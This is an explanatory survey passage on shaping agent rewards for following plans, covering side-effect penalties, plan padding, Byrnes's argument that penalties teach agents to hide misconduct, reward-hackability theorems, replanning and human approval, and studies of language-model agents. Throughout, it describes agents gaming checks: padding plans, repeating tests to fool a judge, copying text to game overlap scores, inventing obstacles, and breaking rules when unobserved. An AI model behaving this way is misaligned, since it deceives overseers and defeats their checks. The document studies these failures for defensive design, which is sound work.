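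Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting. On a scale where 0 means a broken vase and 1 is the best result, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With several versions of the penalty, the agent's average score over 20 runs was 0, so the penalty led it to cause damage that it almost never caused otherwise. A version that penalized only irreversible changes avoided the problem. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to offset.

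Their more general repair compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent then pays for each change once, when it makes it, and cannot stop further charges by reversing it. Every penalty of this type kept the vase safe, but the repair has costs:

- An agent that puts a vase on the belt does damage that appears only later, so the program has to simulate what follows from each action. The experiments used a perfect model of the environment for this.
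- Doing nothing may be a poor standard of comparison. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, so an agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Comparing the current state with the starting state also kept the vase safe, but it led the agent to interfere when other people changed the environment. In a third grid world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. With two of the measures, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating it would have made the starting state impossible to restore. Deviation penalties that ignore who caused a deviation carry the same risk. If a plan requires a door to be open at step six, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from closing it.

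For a plan, the simplest remedy is to penalize a departure when it happens and not cancel the penalty when the agent returns. The agent still has a reason to return, because it can earn the remaining progress rewards only by following the plan. However, the designer has to monitor every step, and even then the agent may reach a planned state that doesn't last. *Incident-Arena* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses a temporary recovery instead of a durable fix to pass the checks. An unannounced later check could catch this, but would delay part of the reward.

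### Writing a plan that is easy to follow

When the agent writes its own plan, it can make the plan longer without doing more useful work. If each completed step earns one unit, adding twenty trivial steps such as "re-read the instructions" to ten real ones raises the available reward from 10 to 30. The designer can fix the total at 10 and divide it equally among the steps, but padding still helps an agent that expects to fail at some of the real ones. Suppose the last three real steps are too hard. The agent would earn 7 units without padding, but 9 with it, because it would complete 27 of the 30 steps. Padding also gives the agent less reason to attempt the three hard steps, which are now together worth 1 unit instead of 3.

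Limiting the number of steps leaves less room for padding. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) prompts a language model for at most 12 subgoals, gives each a budget of steps, and uses a separate prompt to check whether each one is complete. These rules would limit padding, though the paper does not present them as a defence against it. However, they also exclude tasks that need forty steps.

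Agents can also pad the execution of a plan with useless steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a requirement to repeatedly try to fix and retest code. An agent can appear to meet this requirement by running the same test several times, which may mislead a judge model, a language model that scores whether the agent's steps match the plan. The remedy is to check each action for patterns such as consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. A violation earns −1 and anything else earns 0, so the agent cannot gain reward from the check itself.

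*HIPIF* (2026), in which the agent proposes its own subgoals, also limits these rewards to penalties. It penalises only steps that environment feedback clearly shows to be wrong, such as repeating an action under the same subgoal and getting the same result. This avoids many false alarms but leaves doubtful steps unpenalised. *VAGEN* (2025) reports that agents repeated sentences that had earned high rewards, even in states where those sentences were wrong. Its penalty of 0.1 applies only when a response is both repetitive and incorrect, so an agent can still repeat a correct description without losing reward. Agents can also game a reward for resembling the plan, so *Plan Before Search* (2026) stops raising that reward above a threshold to discourage copying.

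A vague plan is harder to deal with than a padded one. Almost any behaviour fits a plan to "look into the problem and take suitable action", so a penalty for deviating from it rarely applies.

Requiring consistency can lead an agent to disclose less, as it did with Cicero, an agent that plays Diplomacy. In this board game, players negotiate before they move. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player involved in Cicero's development, explains that its messages had to match its plans. When Cicero intended to turn on another player, it generated honest messages, but a filter rejected them all as strategically disadvantageous, so it sent none. It sometimes apologised later for missing the other player's message. Cicero was not rewarded for following a plan, but an agent that must act on what it has written could similarly gain by writing less.

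The designer can reject plans whose steps lack checkable results. This takes reviewers' time, and a more specific plan is more likely to go wrong when circumstances change. Requiring checkable results also does not ensure that the agent uses what each step produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool as required and then guess the answer anyway.

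An agent can also avoid deviating by doing nothing. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested penalties for actions that a program can reliably identify as bad, such as destructive commands. When the penalty was the only reward signal, task success fell to zero in every training run. The full method also rewards completing the task, gives credit for taking the compliant action, and starts from a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour.

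On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small language model trained with a penalty for harmful actions committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for a model rewarded only for the outcome. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it had not become passive. Both models completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so the results are better evidence of reduced harm than of good performance.

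Li and Shi recommend penalising bad actions rather than a lack of progress, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive steps is to take none. But penalising only bad actions can miss deviations from a plan, since an agent can skip a safety check without taking any forbidden action. The designer can withhold the reward for the skipped step or penalise the next action that should have waited for it.

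### Learning not to be caught

A deeper objection to penalties concerns what the agent learns from them. In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who writes about the risks of future AI systems that learn in ways similar to the brain, argued that penalising observed misconduct teaches an agent to avoid being caught. His argument can be set out in five premises:

1. The reward depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. A penalty for breaking a rule therefore looks the same as a penalty for getting caught breaking it.
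2. An agent learns to follow a rule only by sometimes breaking it and losing reward.
3. No overseer catches every violation, especially in borderline cases, so some violations pay off.
4. Training therefore reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently and "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" consistently.
5. A capable learning algorithm can learn the second rule even though it is more complicated. Game-playing agents already learn similar exceptions, such as avoiding Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue.

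Byrnes concludes that the agent will come to want to break rules when it can do so undetected. He expects this tendency to extend to misconduct much more serious than any in training.

The stake formula illustrates the first part of the argument. Suppose the checks catch half of all deviations, each deviation gains the agent 4 units, and the penalty for a detected deviation is 9 units. An agent that cannot tell which deviations the checks will catch loses 0.5 units on average by deviating, so it stays on the plan. An agent that can tell gains 4 units from each deviation the checks miss, however large the penalty is, so raising the penalty deters only the first agent.

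A commenter on Byrnes's argument replied that the overseers do not have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them. This is much easier than perfection, though still hard. In the example, it would be enough if the agent could not predict which deviations the checks would miss. Byrnes granted that AI assistants might help overseers keep an equally capable agent from going too far in this direction. But his claim was only about what the agent would do if it were confident of not being caught, and better oversight may prevent the behaviour without removing the motive.

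Byrnes had also objected that the assistants might be untrustworthy. The commenter replied that people could build up oversight in stages, starting with a trustworthy human and using each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next. He doubted this approach for other reasons but accepted it as a valid answer to what he had written.

The commenter also questioned how far the tendency would extend, because training rewards cover a limited period, currently a short one, and should reinforce hidden misconduct only if it increases reward within that period. Byrnes replied that this may not hold for agents that can imagine distant consequences and act on them, as people do when they pursue plans that will take longer than they have been alive.

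Another proposal is to test agents with apparent opportunities to break rules unobserved, and penalise them if they do. Byrnes supports such tests as a check but doubts they would change what the agent wants. An agent caught this way could learn that this opportunity was a trap without learning to dislike real ones.

Byrnes offers an argument rather than an experimental result, and he concedes that his basic case is not airtight, because training often fails to find the strategy that earns the most reward. He also limits the argument mainly to hypothetical brain-like systems and to future language models that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning, which he does not think current models do. For a deviation penalty, the premises about imperfect detection are hard to dispute, but it is unclear whether an agent that learns to deviate when a check is absent would also do so in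 unfamiliar situations where much more is at stake.

Two proposals try to change the motive instead of the penalty. In the follow-up *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes looks for rewards to which his argument would not apply, with human social instincts as a possible model. One commenter had warned that an agent might learn to fake the internal signs of good intentions that such a reward relies on. The other proposal, *the case for satiating cheaply satisfied ai preferences*, suggests giving the AI what it wants when this takes few resources. It describes a scenario where each round of catching and punishing a strategy produces a version that is harder to detect. In the numerical example, if the agent could get the same 4 units by following the plan, it would gain nothing from deviating, even when the checks miss the deviation.

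### What a proxy for the designer's goal can guarantee

A reward for following a plan is usually a proxy, because the designer cares about something else, such as a safe delivery. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when an agent can safely improve its score on a proxy. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy has a higher expected return than another on the proxy but a lower one on the true reward. If the pair is unhackable, raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

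One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 unit to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms that scores higher on it is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

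This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but policies can also involve chance. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers all of these stochastic policies. They write in their abstract that two reward functions can be unhackable over this set only if one of them is constant, meaning it gives every policy the same return. Under the full theorem, two reward functions can also be unhackable if they rank all policies identically.

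The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = sum over all states s and actions a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R is the reward and F is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small change in these visit counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Adjusting a stochastic policy can shift the visit counts in every direction the environment allows, so some pair of policies differs by that change.

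Suppose an agent chooses once, at the start, whether to follow a plan, take a shortcut or stay put. The table gives invented returns for each option under the plan-based reward and the designer's true reward.

| Policy | Plan-based reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the plan | 10 | 10 |
| Take the shortcut | 5 | 2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the plan 45% of the time, otherwise stay put | 4.5 | 4.5 |

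Both rewards rank the first three policies in the same order. But an agent that switches from the mixed policy to the shortcut raises its plan-based reward from 4.5 to 5 while its true reward falls from 4.5 to 2.

A penalty of exactly 3 on the shortcut would make the two rewards agree, but a penalty of 4 would be too large. The shortcut would then earn 1, so the agent would gain by switching to a policy that earns 1.5 by following the plan 15% of the time and otherwise staying put. This switch would lower its true reward from 2 to 1.5. Therefore, no deviation penalty can rule out every change that raises the plan-based reward but lowers the true reward, unless it makes the plan-based reward rank all policies exactly as the designer would.

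The theorem does not show that a trained agent will end up with a bad policy. In the example, following the plan is best under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking, and that their definition may be too strict. The definition also counts cases that training is unlikely to reach, such as a complicated policy with a low proxy reward and a high true one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement clearly too restrictive and argues that a definition should distinguish reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the designer's goal. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and rewards that depend only on the state and action, so it covers a clawback only if the state includes the running total.

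One way to relax the definition is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) does this for the models that planners use to predict the results of actions. It counts a reversal only if one policy is better by more than a tolerance ε in the model and the other is better by more than ε in reality. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.9, so the highest possible return is 10. If the model ignores a one-in-ten chance that each move goes wrong, the paper's bound rules out only reversals larger than about 4.7. If the chance is one in a hundred, it rules out those larger than about 0.8. A planner with a moderately inaccurate model may thus prefer a much worse plan, and rewarding the agent for following that plan would not correct the mistake.

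Restricting the agent's policies can help, but Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds under two natural restrictions, allowing only policies close to the best or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state. Both sets still contain enough slightly different policies for the proof to work.

The result changes when the set of policies is finite, as it is when the agent never chooses at random. Every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so a designer still has to check the chosen plan-based reward against the policies in the set.

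The smallest useful set of policies has two members. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. The proof rules out a reversal between those two policies but covers no others. A designer could limit a plan-following agent to five approved routes and compare the rewards for each. This check would be manageable, but the agent would have no approved response if all five were blocked.

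## When leaving the plan is the right thing to do

An agent makes a forced departure from its plan when chance pushes it off, as when a robot slips sideways. It makes a corrective departure when the plan is wrong, as when the robot goes around a blocked corridor, and an opportunistic departure when it leaves the plan to get more reward, as when the robot saves time by cutting through a ward it should avoid. Designers add deviation penalties to deter opportunistic departures, but a check that only compares the agent's state with the plan registers a deviation in all three cases. It therefore also penalizes agents that had no choice or did the right thing.

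### A closed door, a missing step and a harmful plan

Suppose an agent has completed six steps of the ten-step plan when it reaches a closed door that the plan assumed would be open. It can go round, rejoin the plan and earn the other 4 units, or wait at the door and earn nothing more. If the checks detect every departure, going round is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 4 units. The tempting action in the earlier example was also worth 4 units to an agent that could resume the plan afterwards, so no penalty at this point can deter that action without also deterring the agent from going round the door. With a penalty of 3 units, the agent would gain from either departure, and with a penalty of 5 it would lose from either.

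Full clawback makes the problem worse as the agent advances. An agent that goes round the door after k steps loses k units of reward and can then earn the remaining 10 − k, so the detour increases its total only if it has completed fewer than five steps. After more than five, it gets more reward by standing at the door than by finishing the task.

To treat these departures differently, the designer needs evidence of their cause. A sensor can show that a door is closed, and the program can then waive the penalty for going around it. The blocked squares in Montesino Valle and Cashmore's grid world would be just as easy to verify. But an agent that can close doors could close one to get the waiver, so the program also has to record who closed the door.

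To avoid penalizing forced departures, such as a robot slipping, the program can compare the agent's actions with the plan instead of its states. It then needs a separate rule for the agent's return to the plan, such as applying no penalty while the distance to the plan keeps shrinking.

A missing step is harder to verify. Suppose a plan sends a robot to the third floor but omits calling the lift. If the robot visits all ten planned states and one extra state at the lift button, its coverage is 1 and its off-plan share is 1/11, or about 0.09. The extra state doesn't reduce a reward for coverage, but it does reduce the total reward if every unplanned state is penalized. The program could remove the penalty if the next planned step was impossible without the extra one, but checking this would require an accurate model of the building. The planner may have left out the step because its own model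 didn't include the need to call the lift.

A plan can also become harmful while every step remains possible. If a patient has fallen on a delivery robot's route but there is still room to pass, the robot can keep going, earn its full progress reward and trigger no check. It receives a penalty only if it stops or turns back. An exemption for harmful plans would remove that penalty, but an agent that decides when the exemption applies can also claim it for a shortcut.

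### Plans and departures in coding agents

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined how language-model agents treat a plan when they face no penalty for leaving it. They analysed 21,120 trajectories, each a record of an agent's actions in one run. The agents had to fix reported problems in real software projects using SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, edit and run code. Liu and colleagues tested four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

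The standard plan has four phases: navigating to the relevant code, reproducing the bug with a new test, patching the code and validating the patch with tests. The plan appears in the model's instructions, and nothing enforces it. The study therefore covers prompted agents, not agents trained on a deviation penalty.

Liu and colleagues measured compliance with three fractions:

phase compliance = (plan phases that appear in the run) / (phases in the plan)

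order compliance = (largest number of plan phases that first appear in the planned order) / (phases in the plan)

phase fidelity = (phases in the plan) / (distinct phases in the plan, the run or both)

Phase compliance works like coverage, and phase fidelity falls when the agent does things outside the plan. The overall score is the cube root of the product of phase compliance, order compliance and phase fidelity. An agent that reproduces the bug before navigating but otherwise keeps to the plan has an order compliance of 3/4 and an overall score of 0.91. An agent that skips half the plan, going straight from navigation to the patch and then submitting, still scores 0.63.

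A program assigned each action to a phase. To check it, two of the researchers independently labelled 320 actions, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's. The score doesn't measure how well the agent carries out a phase, so a careless test counts as much as a thorough one.

The table shows what happened on SWE-bench Verified when the researchers changed the standard plan.

| Change to the plan | Effect on the number of issues fixed |
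|---|---|
| Remove the whole plan | Every model fixed fewer, with small drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small and larger ones for the DeepSeek models |
| Remove reproduction | Every model fixed fewer |
| Remove validation | GPT-5 mini did much worse, DeepSeek-V3 only slightly |
| Add runs of the project's existing tests | Little change for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
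| Add a final summary of changes | Little change, except a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Put the patch before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 went from 191 to 196, while GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did moderately worse |
| Repeat the standard plan every five steps | Improvement across the models |

The standard plan helped even models that followed it loosely. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance of the four, yet its success rate fell substantially without the plan. The success rates of GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fell less because they worked in much the same way without instructions. Compliance was higher overall in runs that fixed the issue, though this may partly reflect how hard each issue was.

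Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor, incomplete plan is worse than no plan. For example, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only that phase. The models seem to have treated the omission as an instruction to skip a useful step.

The losses varied between models, and the conclusion may not hold for all of them. DeepSeek-V3's performance fell only slightly when the plan omitted validation, but substantially when it had no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results are difficult to interpret because it produced malformed commands in 349 cases when the plan omitted reproduction. Adding a harmless summary caused the same fault in 413 cases, so the model may have been reacting to any change in its instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* reports that prompting four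 agents to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to their results. Changing the number of tests is different from deleting a phase, but the finding suggests that the missing tests themselves may not have caused the losses.

Some departures from the plan helped. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often ran a project's existing tests, which lowered their fidelity scores even though Liu and colleagues consider this good practice. When the reordered plan put the patch first, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first, which worked better for it. DeepSeek-V3 followed the new order more closely, but its small gain disappeared when the researchers counted only issues with consistent results across three runs of the standard plan.

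The standard plan could keep a model from fixing a bug. Across the four models, removing the plan led to 96 fixes that the same model had not made with it, although only 31 remained after the researchers accounted for random variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the model with the plan wrote an incorrect reproduction test, then kept changing its patch in a futile attempt to pass it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and fixed the bug. Skipping the test seems to have corrected a problem with the plan, but Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have remembered the solution from its training data.

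Reminders improved success in all the models but clearly raised compliance only in DeepSeek-V3. In the other models, they may have worked by refocusing agents on the repair, since Liu and colleagues report that reminders kept agents from exploring irrelevant parts of a project. On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. This comparison used only 31 issues, because the researchers kept those that at least one model could fix with the standard plan.

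Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal for monitoring and training agents, not as an objective to maximise. A penalty for low fidelity would punish Devstral-small for running useful tests, and a penalty for skipped phases would punish a model for abandoning a bad reproduction test. Their experiments do not show how an agent would respond to such penalties in training. It might learn to distinguish good departures from bad ones, or to write a superficial test that satisfies the measure.

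### Learning from a faulty plan

A designer can also let the agent find out where the plan is wrong. Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper, did this with potential-based shaping. Their potential is

Φ = R_goal × b^k / b^n

where R_goal is the task's reward for reaching the goal, k is the highest plan step reached, n is the number of steps in the plan and b is a constant above 1. The potential is zero when the episode ends.

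As in Grzes and Kudenko's maze, the agent loses nothing by skipping steps, so it can pass over unnecessary or impossible ones. If the plan lists steps too early, the agent can skip them and learn to do them when they become necessary. The agent earns no reward from the potential for a step missing from the plan, so it has to discover that step by trial and error on the way to the next listed one. If the plan is ambiguous, for example with a step to pick up any key, the agent earns the same reward for the wrong key as for the right one, but it learns from experience which key opens the door.

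Finding a missing step takes time, and waiting lowers the shaped reward. After the agent reaches a new step, it can make

log(Φ_old/Φ_new) / log γ − 1

further moves before the discounted shaping reward since then falls below zero. In the experiments, γ was 0.99 and b was 32, which gives about 344 moves at every step. With a potential that rises by the same amount at each step, the agent would have about 68 moves after going from step 1 to step 2, but only 9 after going from step 9 to step 10. Late in a long plan, that may be too few to find a missing step.

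Müller and colleagues compared both potentials with ordinary Q-learning, which did not use the plan, and with ASGRL, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal. They ran each method ten times on four small grid-world tasks, with at most 500,000 moves per run.

| Task | What was wrong with the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mario | It omitted a hidden key and a tube, and told the agent to use a ladder that breaks after one use | All methods did well, including Q-learning |
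| Household | It did not specify which key opens which door | Both potentials succeeded reliably, the exponential one sooner, while Q-learning was reliable in only 40% of runs |
| Household with a longer plan | It also had ten useless steps at the start | The exponential potential did best, and the linear one never succeeded |
| Minecraft | It told the agent to collect four pieces of wood at once, though it could carry only one | The exponential potential succeeded in all ten runs, ASGRL in none, and the linear potential unreliably in one |

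The Mario plan was harmful because an agent that took the ladder down could not get back up. The agents overcame it because the task's own reward measured success independently of the plan. Potential-based shaping gives an agent no lasting reason to follow a plan, so the agent can leave a bad plan but can also skip steps that it should follow. If the plan includes a preference that the task's reward omits, such as a safety check, the task's reward won't correct an agent that ignores it.

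### Who may amend the plan

When the plan is part of the specification, the designer needs a rule for permitted departures, and the simplest is a fixed tolerance. *Plan-and-Execute Is Marketing, Not Contract* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co about monitoring agents, suggests starting with unauthorised divergence below 2% of executed actions and plan coverage above 90%. It treats sudden changes in these figures as more important than the exact thresholds.

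A designer who sets a fixed tolerance decides in advance how far an agent may depart from the plan, without knowing why it will. In a run of 200 actions, a 2% limit allows four unplanned actions. An agent that needs six to get around a closed door breaks the limit, while an agent with a clear route can use all four for whatever benefits it most. Raising the tolerance helps the first agent but also gives the second more unplanned actions to exploit.

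tianpan.co also recommends making the agent call a single function before it deviates, which records the step it will skip or replace, its reason and its new action. Such a record makes departures easier to review. But if making the record is enough to authorise the departure, the agent approves its own request and has an incentive to give plausible reasons.

With replanning, a separate planner decides whether to change the plan. Liu and colleagues mention two systems, EAGLET and Plan-and-Act, that use different language models for planning and execution. In such a system, the executor could report the closed door, and the planner could issue a new route. The program would then measure deviation from the new plan, so an executor that followed it would receive no penalty.

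This can separate the two departures that no penalty could separate earlier. Suppose the checks catch half of all unapproved departures, the penalty is 9 units, and asking for a new plan takes time worth 1 unit. The agent can resume the plan even if it is caught. At the closed door, with 4 units left to earn, leaving without approval loses 0.5 units on average, while asking gains 3. For the tempting action worth 4 units, leaving without approval also loses 0.5 units on average, and the planner would refuse a request. The agent therefore asks at the door and doesn't take the tempting action.

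The penalty still matters because it gives the agent a reason to ask for approval. If the checks caught only one departure in ten, leaving the plan at the door without approval would gain 3.1 units, slightly more than asking. Forced departures, such as a robot slipping, need a separate exemption because the agent cannot ask for approval first. Without that exemption, a penalty this large would also give agents a reason to quit early, as false alarms do.

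Replanning can be gamed because the planner often depends on the executor's account of what went wrong. If every plan has ten steps worth one unit of reward each, an executor that has completed seven steps can invent an obstacle and get a new plan worth ten units instead of the remaining three. The designer can limit the new plan's reward to those three units, but an executor that finds the remaining steps difficult could still gain by requesting easier ones. Requiring independent evidence of the obstacle reduces the incentive to invent one. The planner must also know why the original route was chosen, or it may remove a detour that someone wanted.

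The third option is to ask a person. In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), John Schulman proposed that sufficiently capable AI systems should seek human approval before any consequential action, such as making a high-value transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just press "Okay". The system might need to teach them the relevant background and even quiz them.

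Schulman's rule would require an agent to ask before taking a consequential action, whether or not the action is in the plan. A robot could make a minor detour without asking, but it would have to ask before a planned action that had become dangerous. The rule therefore covers the harmful plan, which a check for deviations would miss because the agent is still following the plan. However, the agent would first have to recognise that the action was consequential, and the robot in the corridor might not.

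The person decides whether the action is justified, but Schulman's system decides when to ask, because it enforces the limit on itself. If asking delays its reward, it has an incentive to classify actions as inconsequential. If approval brings more reward, it has an incentive to present the action favourably. A quiz can test whether the person understood the explanation, but not whether the explanation left something out. Ensuring that asking doesn't reduce the agent's reward would weaken the incentive to avoid it, but the agent might then ask so often that people approve requests without reading them.

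Schulman described the idea as preliminary and deeply flawed. He expected pressure to remove the approval step because it would slow systems down. He thought it a more serious problem that regulators would face pressure to stop AI systems from doing work they should be allowed to do. He compared this with union lobbying to keep conductors on New York's subway trains. He saw a more immediate use for approval in assistants that spend a user's money or give the user's credentials to another site.

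## Language-model agents and plans written in words

A program can check whether a robot has reached a planned square by comparing coordinates, but checking whether an agent has carried out a step such as "find out who led the expedition" requires interpreting the agent's text. Liu and colleagues studied coding agents that had only a prompt telling them to follow such a plan. Other designers now train language models with rewards for following plans, and the agents have found ways to earn some of these rewards without doing the work.

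### Grading each action against the plan

*PilotRL* has a judge model grade the agent's actions. The agent works from a numbered list of recommended actions, which it revises after every step. Training has three stages, and only the first rewards adherence directly. In that stage DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, writes the plans and grades the results. The reward is the sum of three normalised scores:

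- **Format:** 1 if the output has the required layout, otherwise 0.
- **Adherence:** 2 if the action fully complies with the current plan step, 1 if it partly complies, and 0 if it doesn't. Using one of several tools that the step calls for counts as partial compliance.
- **Task performance:** 2 if the agent completes the task efficiently, 1 if it completes the task with redundant steps, and 0 if it fails.

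If normalising means dividing each score by its maximum, the totals for four kinds of run are as follows.

| Run | Format | Adherence | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan and succeeds efficiently | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Follows the plan and fails | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ignores the plan and succeeds efficiently | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores the plan and succeeds with redundant steps | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

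An agent that follows the plan but fails the task earns as much as one that ignores the plan and succeeds efficiently, and more than one that ignores the plan and succeeds inefficiently. To rank every success above every failure, a designer would have to give adherence less than half the weight of task performance. That ranking would suit PilotRL because its plan is only a means of completing the task. PilotRL's second stage replaces the adherence score with a score for the quality of the plan, and its third stage rewards only format and task performance.

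The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of tasks, including household chores in a text world and word puzzles. The average score was 69.6 with all three stages and 66.7 without the first. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used no plans and only the format and task scores, averaged 64.6. These differences don't isolate the effect of the adherence score, because removing the first stage also removed its practice with DeepSeek-V3's plans, and the remaining stages received more training to keep the total the same.

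In the model the researchers tracked, adherence rose sharply in the first stage and then held steady, although training no longer rewarded it directly. This suggests that an agent can keep following plans after the reward for doing so ends. But the plan-quality score in the second stage depends partly on how well the agent's actions match the plan. An agent that writes its own plans could raise that score by planning what it was going to do anyway, although this exploit has not been observed. Steady adherence may therefore partly reflect plans that were easier to follow.

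### Rewarding adherence only when the answer is wrong

*Plan Before Search* measures adherence by counting shared words, without a judge. Its agent answers questions that take several searches, such as who built the ship used by the explorer who led the first crossing of Greenland's interior. The agent first lists its sub-questions, which in this example are who the explorer was, which ship he used and who built it. For each one, it then writes its reasoning, searches Wikipedia and summarises what it found.

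The reward for the answer is its F1 score against the correct answer:

F1 = 2 × (number of shared words) / (words in one text + words in the other)

If this score is above zero, the agent receives nothing else. If it is zero, the agent receives

0.1 × R_format + 0.1 × R_plan

R_format is 1 if every required part is present and some reasoning comes immediately before each search. It is 0.5 if every part is present but some search lacks reasoning immediately before it, and 0 if any part is missing. For R_plan, the program computes the F1 score between each sub-question and the matching piece of reasoning, then averages the scores. R_plan is 1 if the average is above 0.25, and otherwise equals the average.

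Word overlap is easy to compute but a crude measure of adherence. Suppose a sub-question has ten words and the agent writes thirty words of reasoning that include six of them. The F1 score is 12/40, or 0.3, which earns the full plan reward regardless of what the other 24 words are. If the agent instead writes a hundred words that include all ten, the score is 20/110, or 0.18. The measure therefore favours a brief restatement of the sub-question over a long attempt to answer it.

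A wrong answer with perfect format and adherence earns 0.2, the sum of the two weights, while a fully correct answer earns 1 whether or not the agent followed its plan. A wrong answer could earn as much only if the two weights added up to 1 or more, for example 0.5 each.

But a partly correct answer with an F1 score below 0.2 earns less than a wrong answer from an agent that followed its plan. Suppose the correct answer is "Fram", the name of the ship, and the agent replies with a ten-word sentence that contains it. The F1 score is 2/11, or about 0.18, so the agent would have earned more by following its plan and naming the wrong ship. The paper adds the extra rewards only on failure to avoid disturbing training on answers that are already partly right. Adding them for every answer would fix this, since a better answer would then always earn more than a worse one with the same format and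 adherence.

The extras can also make a plan worth following even if it lowers accuracy. Suppose an agent always uses the right format, its answers are either fully right or entirely wrong, and it is right 40% of the time when it ignores the plan completely. Its average reward is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. If it follows the plan perfectly, it earns the same average with an accuracy of only 32.5%, since 0.325 + 0.675 × 0.2 = 0.46.

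In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 37.0% of multi-step questions correctly with the plan reward and 35.3% without it. For a version already trained to follow instructions, the figures were 36.9% and 34.4%.

A designer can also make the process reward depend on a good result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method whose process reward depends on the result of running the code. If only successful runs qualify, an agent cannot earn any process reward by following a plan to the wrong result. But the process reward also gives the agent no guidance before its first success, the period when Plan Before Search gives the most.

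### How a reward of 0.1 can spoil training

When the researchers used the average overlap itself as the plan reward, the model began copying its sub-questions word for word into its reasoning, which the threshold of 0.25 is meant to discourage. Training collapsed at around step 90, and the average training score fell from 0.6 to 0.1.

Copying can add at most 0.1 to the reward for a wrong answer, so the agent ended up far worse off even by the reward it was trained on. A likely explanation is the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which PilotRL also uses. For each question, the model produces a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result determines how strongly training reinforces that answer.

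Plan Before Search used groups of five answers. In a group where all five are wrong but correctly formatted, four might have an overlap of 0.25 and earn 0.125 each, while the fifth consists of copied sub-questions and earns 0.2. The average is 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the copied answer gets a normalized score of (0.2 − 0.14)/0.03 = 2. In another group, one answer might be right and earn 1, while the other four earn 0.125 each. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the right answer also gets 2. On a question that the model always gets wrong, copying can therefore be reinforced as strongly as a correct answer is on another question. A small weight on adherence doesn't prevent this, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

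The threshold removes any incentive to copy more once an agent's overlap exceeds 0.25, but it does not penalise copying, which still earns the full plan reward. Average accuracy over all seven test sets fell slightly with higher thresholds, from 43.0% at 0.25 to 42.0% at 0.5 and 41.6% at 0.75.

The same reward for adherence also gave very different results with different starting models. The instruction-trained model produced the right format, but its reasoning was generic and had little to do with its sub-questions. Another model trained well for about 50 steps, but then its format broke down and it stopped earning reward. The researchers solved both problems by first training each model on 4,500 example runs from a small model that had already learned to plan.

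### Adding up the scores of many steps

PilotRL and Plan Before Search keep the total reward for following the plan within fixed limits. If a designer instead adds a reward for every step that a judge approves, an agent can earn more by writing more steps. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in models that write out their reasoning, where the judge is a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the common forms of gaming, in which models reason without solving anything, repeat themselves, use too few or very short steps, or reach correct answers through faulty steps.

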